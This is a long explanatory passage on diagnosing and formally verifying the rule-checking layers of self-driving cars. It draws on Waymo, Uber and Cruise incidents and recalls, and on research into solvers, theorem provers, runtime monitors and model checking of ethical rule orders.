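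Public agreement on the order may be hard to reach. Wongpiromsarn cites research on trajectory preferences that found people disagree about the best way to drive. A regulator can leave the disputed rules unranked, but the car still has to choose, so the developer's tie-breaks need to be open to inspection along with the official order. Companies can also get the order wrong, as a later section shows with Waymo's rules.

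## How the checks fail: conflicting, missing and misapplied rules

When a self-driving car does something dangerous or illegal, engineers have to find the fault before they can choose a repair. A car might fail to slow down for a pedestrian because it didn't detect them, which reordering two rules won't fix, or because it had no rule telling it to slow down, which better cameras won't fix.

### Four questions to ask after a failure

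The engineers need the car's log for the cycles before the event: the proposed trajectories, their violation scores, the car's estimate of its surroundings and the trajectory it carried out. They also need an independent record of the scene, such as hand-labelled video. With both, they can run four tests.

| Question | Test | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Did rules conflict? | Score the harmful trajectory on the true facts | One rule counts against it, but another rule with more priority or weight favours it |
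| Was a rule missing? | Score the harmful trajectory on the true facts | Every rule gives it a score of zero |
| Were the inputs wrong? | Repeat the check with the true facts in place of the car's estimates | The verdict changes |
| Did the fallback do the harm? | Compare the movement with the car's prepared responses | The car was carrying out its fallback manoeuvre |

A rule whose threshold is too lenient also counts as missing, because it gives the harmful trajectory a score of zero. If more than one answer is yes for the same event, the engineers should look for a repair that works even if the other fault comes back.

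Outsiders rarely have the log. In the United States they depend on recall reports, which the manufacturers write, and on two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, shows how much detail a diagnosis takes. For each incident, the agency asked for video, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users and an explanation of the car's decision.

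Waymo's recall reports attribute each decision to the driving system as a whole and do not mention the separate validation layer that the company described in December 2025. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether that layer accepted the trajectories in the Waymo cases below, or whether it examined them at all.

### School buses: two rules in the wrong order

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The cars are also supposed to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, these two aims conflicted. A car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

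The feature for priority vehicles existed before the problem, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way.

An example shows how a change in prediction can expose a fault in the order of the rules. The scores are illustrative. Waymo does not disclose whether it uses a strict order, weights or something else to rank its rules. The blocking score is how many seconds the car holds up the bus. The school-bus score comes from the temporal-logic rule in the section on traffic law.

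| Trajectory | Blocking score if the bus is predicted to stay | Blocking score if the bus is predicted to leave | School-bus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Drive past at 8 m/s | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |

If the blocking rule ranks first, the car's choice depends on what the software predicts the bus will do. When it predicts that the bus will stay, the two trajectories tie on blocking, so the school-bus rule decides and the car waits. When it predicts that the bus is about to leave, the blocking rule decides and the car drives past the stop arm. If the school-bus rule ranks first, the car waits in both cases. The wrong order can therefore go unnoticed until the two rules disagree, and successful school-bus stops before then, however many, are not evidence that the order is right.

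Two of the four answers are yes in this case, because the rules conflicted and the car wrongly predicted that a bus loading children was about to leave. Waymo's new software no longer ranks moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. Changing the order of the rules is a more reliable repair than correcting the prediction, since predictions will sometimes be wrong again. But if an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car, a strict version of the new order keeps the car where it is until the bus has finished loading. The designer could add a narrow exception, such as letting the car pull to the side without passing the bus.

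Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded in. The company found the event through its own monitoring. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events identified the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. It counted 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after replacing the software.

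Before any car carried out the manoeuvre, Waymo could in principle have replayed recorded school-bus stops through the old and new software and counted how often each version classed the waiting car as an obstruction. A jump in that count would have revealed the conflict. After any change to the prediction software, the same comparison is useful for every pair of rules that could conflict.

### The school-bus incidents after the fix

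On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fix worked, after finding "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), published in Claims Journal. It remains open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

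Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total, it is hard to interpret the claim that "most" incidents came after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If 60 of every 100 incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7. If 90 did, it rose from 1.1 to 2.6. The two rates are equal when about 80% of incidents came after the fix. Fleet growth and changes in reporting would also alter the comparison. Even a lower rate needs an explanation, because the fix was supposed to remove the cause.

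Local counts show that the incidents continued, but not how often. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official's email to Waymo on 24 November 2025, refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district in Texas. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's count as 24 by mid-January. Reuters still gave 19 for Austin in November 2026, along with six for Atlanta, so its Austin figure appears to be a year old.

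Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and favoured further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. Waymo's own count of every encounter with a stopped bus, and of every time a car left too early, would be better evidence. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters.

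The incidents may also have more than one cause. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. A rule that applies only when a school bus is *ahead* might not cover a car approaching from the side, however high the rule ranks. Waymo's recall report describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again, but does not discuss an approach from the side.

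The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, and repeated the request in January. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way would work whatever the cause, but Waymo would provide no service at those times.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

A missing rule is harder to spot than a conflict because no violation score rises. In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could enter construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into lanes where work was under way.

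Waymo says the May events happened because its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. By the four tests, that is a conflict, a wrong input, or both. The remedy suggests a missing rule as well. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it detects that the car *may* be in one. The old software apparently had no adequate response to a possible construction zone.

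Physical safety rules alone don't keep a car out of a closed lane, and can make it more likely to enter one. A closed lane is usually empty, so a trajectory into it can score perfectly on distance to other vehicles, while staying in a crowded open lane scores worse. The checker needs a separate rule that treats a line of cones as a boundary.

The car also needs to decide how likely a construction zone must be before it slows down. Suppose slowing for nothing does 1 unit of harm, and driving through a real construction zone at speed does 100. If *p* is the probability that the zone is real, slowing is better whenever p × 100 is greater than (1 − p) × 1, which is true for any *p* above about 1%. A rule that waits until the car is more than 50% sure would act far too late. On a fast road, slowing needlessly also risks a collision from behind, so the real threshold would be higher than in this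 example.

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures, but a month later cars got into construction zones by a different route. Seven entries in one day also show a weakness of fleets, since every car runs the same software and can repeat the same mistake. One safeguard is to close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a construction zone there. Waymo doesn't give the times or exact places of the seven events, so it is unclear how many this would have prevented.

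Waymo restricted freeway driving again after the May events. It began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff do more to help a car that enters one.

A recall from the month before is a clearer example of a missing rule. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The detection was correct, and Waymo mentions no competing rule, but the car had no effective rule requiring it to stop for such water. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so it has to judge the water from at least that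 far away.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. Waymo could have found the gap earlier by searching its logs for every moment when a car had detected possibly impassable water and was still moving towards it.

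### Santa Monica: was a lawful speed slow enough?

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV while crossing the street away from any junction, and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

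Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. By its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). If so, the car's faster reaction cut the energy of the impact by more than four-fifths.

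But the comparison concerns how the car reacted, and NHTSA is also investigating whether it approached with appropriate caution, given the nearby school and the time of day. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before the collision. Steady braking over a fixed distance lowers the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point and at the same rate would have stopped before reaching the child if its speed had been below √253, or 15.9 mph. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo's figures are rounded and a slower car would have reached the spot later, when the child might have been somewhere else. Even so, an approach less than 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

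The car could have stayed within the speed limit and still been going too fast for the circumstances. The limit where it hit the child was 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that the limit had risen from 15 mph only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, and infers that the car was probably speeding just before the crash. But the car could have sped up legally after the limit changed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 8 m/s² takes about 3 m, which leaves 9 m after the change, and a gentle acceleration of 0.7 m/s² is enough to go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance.

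If so, the missing rule is one about hidden people. The duty in RSS to be careful where visibility is poor describes the aim, and a checker could test it by assuming that a child may run out from behind any large object near the path. If the child would first be visible at a distance *s*, the car's speed *v* has to satisfy

v·ρ + v²/(2b) ≤ s,

where ρ is the response time and *b* is the braking rate. With ρ = 0.3 s and b = 8 m/s², a distance of 5 m allows 6.9 m/s (15 mph), and 3 m allows 4.9 m/s (11 mph). Applied beside every parked car in a city, this rule would make driving very slow, so a designer would probably tighten it only when there are signs of children. At the time of the crash there were several: the hour, the school, the crossing guard and the other children.

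Waymo could also look for this fault without waiting for a collision. It could search recorded drives for moments when a car passed a parked vehicle near a school too fast to have stopped for a child stepping out.

The NTSB released preliminary information in March. In November 2026, Reuters and St-Pierre reported that investigations into the collision had begun, but gave no outcome.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

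The known sequence of events in one of the Austin incidents after the software fix suggests that the car received a wrong input. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was driving towards a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

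Reordering the rules could not have prevented this. Once the software accepts that no signal is active, the school-bus rule assigns a score of zero to driving on, so the rule's rank makes no difference. The checker can test a route that a remote worker suggests, but here the worker told the software that no signal was active, and a checker that relies on that information will accept the trajectory.

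The car could instead treat the answer as evidence to combine with its own. Suppose its cameras put the probability of an active signal at 90%, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "no", the probability is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155,

or about one in six. If the cameras had started at 50%, it would be 2%. A rule could therefore let the car leave only when the combined probability is low enough, and otherwise make it wait or ask a second worker. The cost is a false rejection now and then, when the car waits for a parked bus with no signals on.

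If the car's own estimate was high, the disagreement between the cameras and the worker would have been a warning. The NTSB has not published that estimate or explained why the worker answered no. Waymo could also measure how often its workers err by sending them recorded scenes with known answers. On 3 December, almost six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked for the criteria that the car or a remote worker uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped bus.

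Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo had said in December that its updated cars did better than people in such situations, which may be true on average. The NTSB is still investigating this and the other Austin incidents and aims to issue safety recommendations.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car, and the crash is the most thoroughly documented case of wrong inputs. The NTSB published its final report in 2019.

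The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. That was four times the distance it needed to stop if it braked at 7 m/s². But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

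Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. It needed at least two positions to work out her speed and direction, but after a change of label it had only one, and it often treated her as stationary in another lane. A rule about keeping clear of moving objects would have allowed the car to drive straight on, although she was walking steadily into its path.

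The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because the system produced many false alarms, Uber had added a one-second delay, called *action suppression*, during which the car held back emergency braking while the software verified the hazard and the human operator could take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained. Uber's system was also designed to brake fully only if that could still prevent a collision, so the car just sounded a warning and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Full braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the speed to about 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

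The operator was looking at a phone instead of the road, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The car's inputs were wrong, it had no rule for pedestrians outside crossings, and the delay used up most of the time left to correct either fault.

The NTSB's report does not identify a separate checker within Uber's software. The car had an independent safeguard, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off for automated driving. One reason was that the brakes were not designed to prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three.

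Engineers could have found the tracking fault by counting how often each object's label changed and comparing the object's predicted path before and after each change. The false alarms also showed that the car's perception of the road was not reliable enough to brake on, and the delay hid this weakness without fixing it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A checker can go further and avoid relying on the label. If an object may be a pedestrian or a bicycle, the checker can keep the trajectory out of every area that either could reach.

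### Cruise: the fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the car travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph with her beneath it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

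The car was designed to pull over after some collisions to clear the road. In its November 2023 recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the collision detection software had wrongly identified a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact but stay where it was after a frontal one. The fallback therefore acted on a wrong input and caused a second injury. Cruise did not say in the report whether any other component checked the path of the pull-over before the car moved.

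Correcting the classification is not enough, because a fallback that depends on knowing exactly how a crash happened can fail if the crash damages or blocks the sensors. After contact with a person, the safer default is for the car to stay still unless it has positive evidence that nobody is under or against it. Cruise's update made its cars remain stationary in such cases. Stopping in a traffic lane can also be dangerous, so the designer still has to specify what evidence is enough to justify moving.

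Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 5 million miles has a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision. Engineers could have found the fault sooner by simulating a person at each position around and beneath the car after an impact, then testing whether the first metre of every fallback manoeuvre was clear.

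The case also shows how much outside investigators depend on a company's disclosures to diagnose a failure. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to NHTSA. The report left out the dragging, and without that fact the crash looks like a collision that a human driver started and the car could not avoid. In the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA is investigating what the Waymo car did after the impact as well as before it.

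## Proving properties of the rules and the checker

Waymo found the conflict between its school-bus rule and its rule about blocking other vehicles only after its cars had driven past stopped buses. *Formal verification* can reveal some faults of this kind earlier. It uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas a test drive shows this only for the cases that came up. For a check stage, engineers would want to establish four things:

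1. The rules are consistent, so the car never gets into a situation where it has to break one.
2. A car that obeys the rules is safe in a mathematical model of traffic.
3. The checker's code implements the rules.
4. The model matches the road that the car is on.

Nobody can prove the fourth in advance, so the car has to keep testing it as it drives.

### Searching for conflicts with a solver

Engineers can use a *solver*, as IVEX does, to find situations in which no action satisfies every rule. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist.

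*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) contains a list of ten driving rules in temporal logic. Two of them are

- G(pedestrian ⟹ wait)
- G((¬stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) ⟹ move forward)

A solver would return the case of a road with a pedestrian but no stop sign or traffic light, where the rules require the car to both wait and move forward. The engineers must also state that a car cannot do both at once, or the solver will report that doing both satisfies the rules. Adding "∧ ¬pedestrian" to the second rule's condition removes the conflict.

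Other conflicts depend on what has already happened. Suppose one rule forbids stopping on a railway crossing, and another requires the car to stop for anyone on a pedestrian crossing 3 m beyond the rails. A 5-metre car is driving over the rails when a pedestrian steps out. The car has broken no rule so far, but if it stops in time, its rear will be on the rails. This is a *situational conflict*, which *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines as a history that breaks no rule but has no continuation that satisfies them all. The repair is a rule that applies earlier, such as one against driving onto the rails until there is room beyond the pedestrian crossing.

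*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that searches for situational conflicts in social, legal and ethical rules. It can also show that a set of rules is *insufficient*, meaning that a machine could obey all of them and still do something its designers want to prevent. That check could reveal a missing rule like the one in Waymo's flood recall, but only if somebody had already thought of the danger and written it down.

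The tool's report names the rules involved. In a health-monitoring example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's new consent settings ruled out outdoor tracking while the system was already tracking the patient outdoors. The controller could not follow the new settings without breaking the monitoring requirement.

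Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more rules. If a car can only stop, stay in its lane or change lanes, and three rules each forbid a different one of these, any two rules leave an option but all three leave none. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends using one method to examine the timing of rules in pairs and another to examine the whole set.

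### Conflicts among motorway rules

Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, applied a solver to nine motorway rules that other researchers had formalised. For each set of rules, the software checks whether they can all apply at once and, if so, whether a car can obey them all. It uses a strict model of vehicle motion for the first check and a very loose one for the second, so it reports a conflict only if the situation is physically possible and even a car with unrealistic abilities could not obey every rule.

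Nine rules produced up to 2,304 cases to check. The software inferred most of the answers from earlier ones and sent only 467 cases to the solver. The analysis took about 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop. At the same rate per case, checking every pair and triple of the 111 German motorway rules mentioned earlier would take about 32 hours.

Three of the nine rules each conflicted with the other two. One banned every lane except the right-hand one, so the other two, which were about changing lanes, could never apply. Those two conflicted with each other because of how they were translated into formal logic. The rule against overtaking on the right had an exception for acceleration lanes, which the translation turned into a duty to be on one. A solver's output does not show whether the law or its translation caused a conflict, so a person has to examine each one.

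Becker's method also misses some conflicts, because it checks only whether *some* trajectory satisfies the rules, and that trajectory includes the movements of the other cars. Rules that a car can obey only when its neighbour makes room would pass. A car needs the stronger guarantee that it has a permitted action whatever the others do within the assumed limits. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* proposes a different search, which models each traffic rule as a small machine with a clock and uses a program called UPPAAL to explore how the machines interact.

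Some conflicts will remain after every repair, because other drivers can cause them. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light behind two stationary vehicles while an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The car may have to use the emergency lane, which traffic law forbids, and must also keep away from a cyclist. The method always requires the car to stay on drivable ground and looks for a compromise among the other rules that no alternative beats on every count. By searching for such conflicts before deployment, designers can at least learn that they need a priority order for this case.

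### Why the stopping points stay in order

Once the rules are consistent, the next step is to prove that they prevent collisions. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved this for the RSS rules on distance along a lane. They used KeYmaera X, a *theorem prover* (a program that checks each step of a proof) that handles systems combining a computer's sudden decisions with continuous motion.

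Their model has a rear car and a front car, and repeats two steps:

1. If the gap is at least the RSS distance, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If it is shorter, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until it stops, and the front car may do anything except brake harder than b_max.
2. Both cars move with the chosen accelerations for any length of time up to the response time ρ.

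The proof has to cover every choice and any number of repetitions. It does so with a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that each repetition preserves. Here the invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car, and that their stopping points are in the same order:

x₁ + v₁²/(2·b_min) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2·b_max).

The left side is where the rear car would stop if it braked at b_min, and the right side is where the front car would stop if it braked at b_max.

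In the earlier RSS example, both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 43.2 m, b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². Measured from the rear car's starting position, the rear car's stopping point is at 50 m and the front car's is at 68.2 m. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². This moves the rear car's stopping point forward to 68.2 m and leaves the front car's unchanged. The gap is now too short, so the rear car has to brake. Its stopping point cannot move further forward as long as it brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car's cannot move back because the front car may not brake harder than 8 m/s².

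Strauss and Mitsch split the formulas in the remaining arithmetic into smaller steps by hand. A computer can in principle settle this arithmetic by itself, but the formulas were too complicated for it to finish in a reasonable time.

They also proved that, under the rule's assumptions, the RSS distance is the shortest starting distance that prevents a collision in the worst case. A designer who finds the rule too cautious therefore has to change one of those assumptions, such as the response time.

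Strauss and Mitsch's proof, like the original RSS proof, requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. They also proved the rule for cars driving towards each other in one lane. They have not proved the sideways rules, so their result does not cover a car that cuts in. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends RSS proofs to junctions, provided all vehicles comply with the rules.

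A rule can prevent collisions between two cars and still have unwanted consequences. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations and showed that a car may obey RSS and still help cause an accident. They argue that ordinary temporal logic suits duties poorly. If engineers write "the car ought to keep its distance" as "the car always keeps its distance", a car that gets too close contradicts the formula. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the formula can't guide what the car does next. A logic of obligations can express what the car ought to do after it fails in a duty.

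### From the model to the code

The model permits a range of accelerations, but a real controller has to pick one. Strauss and Mitsch connect the two by proving *refinement*, meaning that the controller can reach only states the model can reach. For example, a controller that always accelerates at the maximum rate when the gap is safe stays within the permitted range, so the model's safety proof also applies to it. The designer also has to choose the length of each control cycle and decide whether the car brakes when the gap is exactly the RSS distance.

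Strauss and Mitsch then translate the controller into Python and prove that the translation adds no behaviour. Their proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Such an error could change the decision when the gap is very close to the limit. Calculating with guaranteed upper and lower bounds would solve this. The proof also doesn't cover the processor or the software that runs the Python program.

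Copying can introduce errors too, because a theorem prover checks the formulas entered into it, not those printed in the article. The article's distance formula has ½·a where it should have ½·a·ρ², and its printed invariant has v₁ on both sides, so an engineer who copied these formulas into a checker would be using rules that nobody has proved. With a response time of 2 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the printed distance formula gives a result 4.5 m too short.

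Verifying a whole driving system in this way would take far too much work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system core with about 10,000 lines of code. Its verification took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. That effort is a practical reason to rely on a small verified checker, like their certificate monitor, for the guarantee and leave the planner unverified.

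### When the road leaves the model

*ModelPlex*, a method that Strauss and Mitsch also use, turns a verified model into a monitor. The monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from one measurement to the next. If so, the safety proof still applies. Most of the mathematical work happens in advance, so the car only has to insert its measurements into a formula.

Strauss and Mitsch tested a monitor in simulation with a faulty controller, which let the rear car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking as RSS prescribes would still have prevented a collision. They left the faulty controller in control, and the rear car hit the front car.

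A monitor can also test the model's assumptions about motion. Suppose the car commands braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road. Its speed should fall by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second. If it falls by only 0.3 m/s, the measurement doesn't match the model, but a speed sensor that is wrong by 0.1 m/s could give the same reading on a dry road. Over a full second the difference grows to 1 m/s, which is easier to distinguish from noise, but by then a car that started at 20 m/s has travelled about 18 m.

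An alarm can also come too late. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allows at most 8, a rear car that kept the required 43.2 m is already 5 m too close. It can brake harder than b_min and may still avoid a collision, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to assumptions about people. Their example is a cruise control whose software crashes if the driver presses the brake and accelerator together. Four yes-or-no facts about the car and driver give 16 combinations. Assuming that nobody presses both pedals cuts these to 12, which makes the search faster but hides the fault. Ferrando and colleagues therefore use the same description of the environment for the proof and a monitor. If the monitor detects a violation in testing, engineers correct the description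 and repeat the proof. If it detects one on the road, the car hands over to a person or a fail-safe system.

Forecasts of other road users are assumptions of this kind. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that judges each action the car could take separately. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 5 m/s must move into one of two lanes, each with another car 5.5 m ahead. The car in the right lane is moving at 2 m/s, so choosing that lane would lead to a collision in about 1.8 seconds, which breaks a two-second rule. The car in the left lane is also moving at 5 m/s, so choosing that lane passes.

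The checker assumes that the other cars keep their current acceleration. If the car in the left lane brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it stops after 3.1 m, and the car behind reaches it in about 1.7 seconds. Choosing the left lane then breaks the rule as well. Labzhaniia and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast.

### Proving that a design raises no false alarms

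The proofs so far concern missed hazards. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, addresses false rejections in a doer/checker design. The planner and the checker each calculate their own *free space*, the area where the car can safely drive. The checker's simpler software may mark a larger area around a parked car as occupied than the planner does, and then reject a safe trajectory that crosses the edge of that area.

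Their solution is for the checker to send its estimate of the free space to the planner, which plans only within the area that is free in both estimates. A faulty checker cannot make this area dangerous, because combining the estimates can only remove space from the planner's own.

The proof of the design uses *k-induction*. The computer first shows that a property holds in every state the system can reach in its first *k* steps. It then shows that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next. Together, these results show that the property holds on drives of any length. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and the computer checked the proof in seconds.

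The result is that if the planner works correctly, the car carries out the planner's intended trajectory unless the checker has a fault. This depends on several assumptions:

- At most one of three parts fails at a time: the planner, the checker's perception, or the component that compares the trajectory with the free space.
- If the comparing component fails, it sends no trajectory at all.
- When the planner and the checker both work correctly, the planner can always find a suitable trajectory in the shared free space.

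The proof depends heavily on the last assumption, which stipulates that such a trajectory exists. Suppose a car 2 m wide has to pass through a gap of 2.8 m, and the checker adds a margin of half a metre on each side. The shared free space is then 1.8 m wide, narrower than the car, so the planner has nothing to propose and the car stops, even though the checker has not rejected a safe trajectory. The proof also leaves out missed hazards and treats perception as a function whose contents do not matter.

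### Model checking an ethical order

*Model checking* is another way to cover every case. A program explores every possible run of a system and tests each against a requirement, instead of building a proof from steps. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied it to software that uses an ethical ranking to choose between plans.

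One of their cases is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its principles, starting with the most important, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property.

| Landing place | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | do not damage property |
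| Field with people in it | do not harm people |

The model checker checked every combination of available landing places and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports a related result for its software, which never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical if it has an ethical one. If it has none, it chooses the least unethical plan.

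These results depend on the information the software receives about each plan. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the plans arrive already labelled with the principles they affect. If the planner fails to detect the people in a field and labels it empty, the aircraft may land there even though the proof is correct.

The proof also does not show that the order is right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish between checking that the software follows its stated order and checking that the order produces the right action in specific scenarios, which people have to choose and judge. In one project they verified that a robot followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which have obvious shortcomings and served only as test material.

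Their smart home example shows why the scenarios matter. The home had to evacuate people from a fire at night, and its software followed the *doctrine of double effect*, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had assigned −1 to turning on the lights, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the software counted the lights as a bad means to a good effect and ruled out the evacuation. Each part of the specification looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. A requirement that the home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night, exposes the problem.

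The illustration of Waymo's school-bus fault has the same structure. If the software ranks not blocking the bus above staying stopped, a proof that it follows this order succeeds even though the car can drive past an extended stop arm. When the requirement is that the car never does this, the model checker finds the violation and returns the sequence of events that leads to it.

### Testing for banned information

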